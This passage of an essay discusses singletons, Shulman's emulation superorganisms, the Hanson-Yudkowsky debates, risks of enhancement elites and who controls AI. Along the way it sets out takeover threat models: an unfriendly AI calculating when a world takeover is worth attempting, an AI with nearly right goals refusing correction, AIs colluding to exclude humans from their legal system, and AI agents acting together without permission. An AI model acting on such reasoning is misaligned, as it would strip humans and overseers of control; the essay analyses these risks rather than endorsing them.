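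Hanson wrote that he might well join a coalition trying to build a friendly AI first if Yudkowsky was right about the speed.

### Copies that act as one

Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that emulations could produce a singleton without any sudden leap in intelligence. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members would each accept deletion to advance the group's aims.

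He thought some people would make willing members. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her life's work. Others might think they lose little if a copy made the night before replaces them, because this is much like waking up with no memory of an evening out. Whoever ran the project could choose such people to copy.

These groups would have a large economic advantage. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete it before it got tired. The employer could also try a new training method on thousands of copies and keep only the best. Emulations that refused deletion would cost more to employ. Once competition had pushed wages down to the price of the computers they ran on, even a small difference in cost could drive them out of the market.

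Resetting copies would also guard against value drift. The group could test one saved emulation thoroughly, then staff a whole army, police force and civil service with copies of it, replacing each copy before its values changed. It could assign one loyal copy to watch each resident. Shulman pointed out that a government could use such a force to uphold a liberal constitution or to run a permanent totalitarian state.

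He also expected superorganisms to be more willing to fight. He imagined an attack that would destroy the enemy, but 90 per cent of the attackers would die in the retaliation. Ordinary people would regard that as a catastrophe, but a superorganism deletes and replaces its members every day, so it could regard the loss as routine.

Several superorganisms could also merge into a singleton by agreement. Each would put its own copies on joint inspection teams. These teams could look anywhere but send out only short public messages, and resetting the inspectors afterwards would keep them from passing on military secrets.

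Hanson doubted that any of this would scale to the whole world. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observed that teams and firms share values far more than nations do, and that winning organisations have rarely achieved strong loyalty on a large scale. Copies doing different jobs would learn different things, which might be impossible to merge, and resetting them all to one version would hold back innovation. Hanson thought property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same gains more cheaply. An emulation could even agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for it.

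This is a good reply to the economic argument but a weaker one to the military argument. A ruler may value police who never disobey over inventive ones, and trade cannot easily supply that kind of loyalty.

Human emulations are probably decades away, but AI companies can already run many copies of one model. The attack on Hugging Face showed that large groups of AI agents can work together without permission, though they were far from acting as a single agent.

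### When the wrong power wins

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom divides global disasters into endurable ones, from which humanity could recover, and terminal ones, from which it could not. By his standard, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable. Extinction and the permanent loss of most of what people could have achieved are terminal, so people can't learn to avoid them by trial and error.

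| Who holds the power | Possible failure | Way back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI with goals unrelated to people | Extinction | None |
| An AI with nearly right goals | People survive in a form they would have hated | None, unless the AI accepts correction |
| A biologically enhanced elite | Oppression | Division, revolt or the rulers' deaths |
| Enhanced human minds running on computers | Oppression or torture without end | Perhaps none |

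The third row is closest to what Vinge feared when he wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". Such people might be thoroughly selfish, but they would also quarrel, grow old and depend on others for food and protection. If each generation of rulers had a one in five chance of losing power or giving it up, their rule would have a 67 per cent chance of ending within five generations. An AI that protected its goals would have no such chance of losing power or giving it up.

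An elite might also be easier to bargain with than an unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky illustrated such an AI's choice with payoffs of 10 for trading with people and 1,000 for taking over the universe. If a failed attempt left it with nothing, the AI would do better on average by trying whenever its chance of success was above 1 per cent. Most people value further gains less as they get more. Someone for whom ruling the world was worth only twice as much as a comfortable life would need a better than even chance of success to justify trying. But some people want power without limit, and they are more likely than others to seek it.

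Yudkowsky fears that failed human upgrading might end worse than failed AI, with insane rulers who keep people alive to suffer. This makes some sense, because a damaged human mind might still care about people and want to dominate or punish them, while an AI with unrelated goals has no reason to keep them alive.

That outcome also requires rulers who never die and whom nobody can overthrow. Biological enhancement makes neither possible, so his claim applies mainly to the last row, where rulers could back themselves up and use loyal copies as police. An AI with nearly right goals could be just as bad, since it too would have reasons to keep people alive.

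How the two failures compare depends on how often failed enhancement ends in endless torture. If endless torture is ten times as bad as extinction, and people eventually recover from every other failure of enhancement, then failed enhancement is worse on average only if more than one failure in ten ends in endless torture. That rate seems much too high for people a little smarter than Einstein, but nobody can say whether it is too high for minds that edit themselves without limit.

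### Who would get enhancement

A small rise in a group's average IQ could greatly increase its share of the people with the highest IQs. If a tenth of families used embryo selection and their children gained 7 IQ points, those children would make up about 32 per cent of everyone with an IQ above 145, assuming the families were otherwise average. With a gain of 50 points, they would make up about 98 per cent. The 7-point gain would worsen an existing inequality, while the 50-point gain would nearly reserve the most demanding jobs for one group. Vinge already expected automation to leave truly productive work to a smaller and smaller elite.

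The first users of embryo selection would probably be rich, since they can afford IVF and large numbers of embryos. Prices might then fall, as they have for DNA sequencing, but the first group would already hold many of the best positions before children born twenty years later could compete for them. Public funding would narrow the gap sooner and make it harder for any one group to dominate, though it would also bring more clever people into AI research.

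Even if enhancement were free, parents who did not want it could feel pressure to accept it. If a university has a fixed number of places, parents who refuse enhancement lower their child's chances of getting one. A government that feared falling behind another country might make enhancement compulsory. The children could not consent in either case. Governments might also try to select for obedience, though too little is currently known about the genetics of personality for this to work well.

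### Who controls AI

Access to AI is already an urgent question. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable systems, and their executives largely decide what to build, whom to sell it to and what to hold back. In 2026, for example, OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. That seems to have been a responsible decision, but the public had no vote on it.

These executives still face pressure from competitors, from governments that can regulate them, and from employees, who can resign in protest as Jacob Coxon did. Much of this pressure works because a company needs people. If AI systems did its research, wrote its software and ran its security, employees could no longer apply pressure by refusing to work. A company's leaders could become harder to restrain within a few years, whereas an enhanced elite would take decades to grow up.

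Governments might step in before then. Shulman, who contributed to the 2008 debate, very much doubted that an American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a system under private control. Nationalising it would give power to people with more public legitimacy, at least in a democracy, but those people would also command an army.

Yudkowsky meant coherent extrapolated volition partly to give rival AI projects less reason to fight. He argued that two projects would have good reason to fight if one planned to build libertarianism into its AI and the other social democracy. Projects that all planned to ask what humanity would want could cooperate, he thought, because it would matter much less which of them won. But companies mostly sell AI that follows its user's or owner's instructions, so it matters a great deal who wins.

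### Whether anyone should seek a singleton

In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he found a future without a singleton obviously abhorrent. If many independent powers can attack one another, they have to spend much of what they own on defence. In space they might race to seize resources, and the winners would be those who used nearly everything they found to spread faster. Hanson had described this danger himself and called it "burning the cosmic commons". If nobody can enforce rules everywhere, nobody can stop a sadist with enough computing power from creating and torturing vast numbers of minds in private.

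One reader of *Singletons Rule OK* took the pluralist side, fearing any government with absolute power, even a democratic one. The reader preferred rival powers to a singleton, even with many casualties, because a tyrant would eventually capture the singleton and freedom could not be recovered. Yudkowsky replied that Lord Acton's warning about power corrupting applied to humans, and that an AI would not develop that weakness unless somebody built it in. This is a fair reply for an AI designed from scratch, but it is less convincing for one that learned from human writing, and it does not address a singleton ruled by humans.

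Hanson worried more about how anyone would gain such power. In his view, a project that announces a plan for its AI to take over the world is declaring total war on everyone else. Others may then feel forced to fight, even if the plan could never have worked. He also noted that competitors who are behind have the most to gain from a risky new technology, so talk of a decisive race could encourage them to gamble on it. Yudkowsky objected that he had not attacked anybody and that writing a program was not war. But rivals cannot easily tell whether a program is really meant to benefit everyone, so Hanson's fear seems reasonable even if the project's intentions are good.

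In Hanson's alternative, property rights would survive while new kinds of mind did most of the work, and people who no longer produced anything would keep a tiny share of an enormous economy. Someone whose share fell to a thousandth of its present size while the economy grew a millionfold would still be a thousand times richer. Yudkowsky expected AIs to easily agree among themselves to cut humans out of their legal system. Hanson thought future minds would protect at least some old property rights, such as rights to land and sunlight, to keep the peace among themselves. That might hold while humans were useful or dangerous to cross, but it would give little protection to people who were neither.

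Competition could also change the competitors. Shulman expected emulations to risk their sanity or values to keep up, as Sotala feared people who edit their own minds would. Another reader of *Singletons Rule OK* doubted that evolution would have time to change competitors in space. Even if there were $10^{22}$ stars to settle, colonies that doubled in number each generation would reach them all in about 73 generations. But minds that rewrite themselves could change far more in 73 generations than animals could.

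One argument in the same discussion is that people who are unsure what is right should favour a singleton, because it can dissolve itself if it turns out to be a mistake, whereas nobody can recall a wave of colonists. This works only if the singleton is willing to give up power, which a bad one would not be.

The two sides disagree less than the word "singleton" suggests. Yudkowsky would settle for certain stable rules that applied everywhere. He suggested that uploaded people set up a shared constitution, controlled by majority vote, if AI could not improve itself fast enough to take over. Pluralists who wanted neighbours to band together against a torturer were also asking for a shared rule and a way to inspect what the neighbours were doing.

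A halt to AI development would also need a controlling power, but a limited one. It would have to bind every country that could build dangerous AI, but not decide how people live, and several governments could enforce the halt together without any of them ruling the others. Inspectors who could count chips and read electricity meters would have far less power to abuse than a police force with one loyal copy for every resident.
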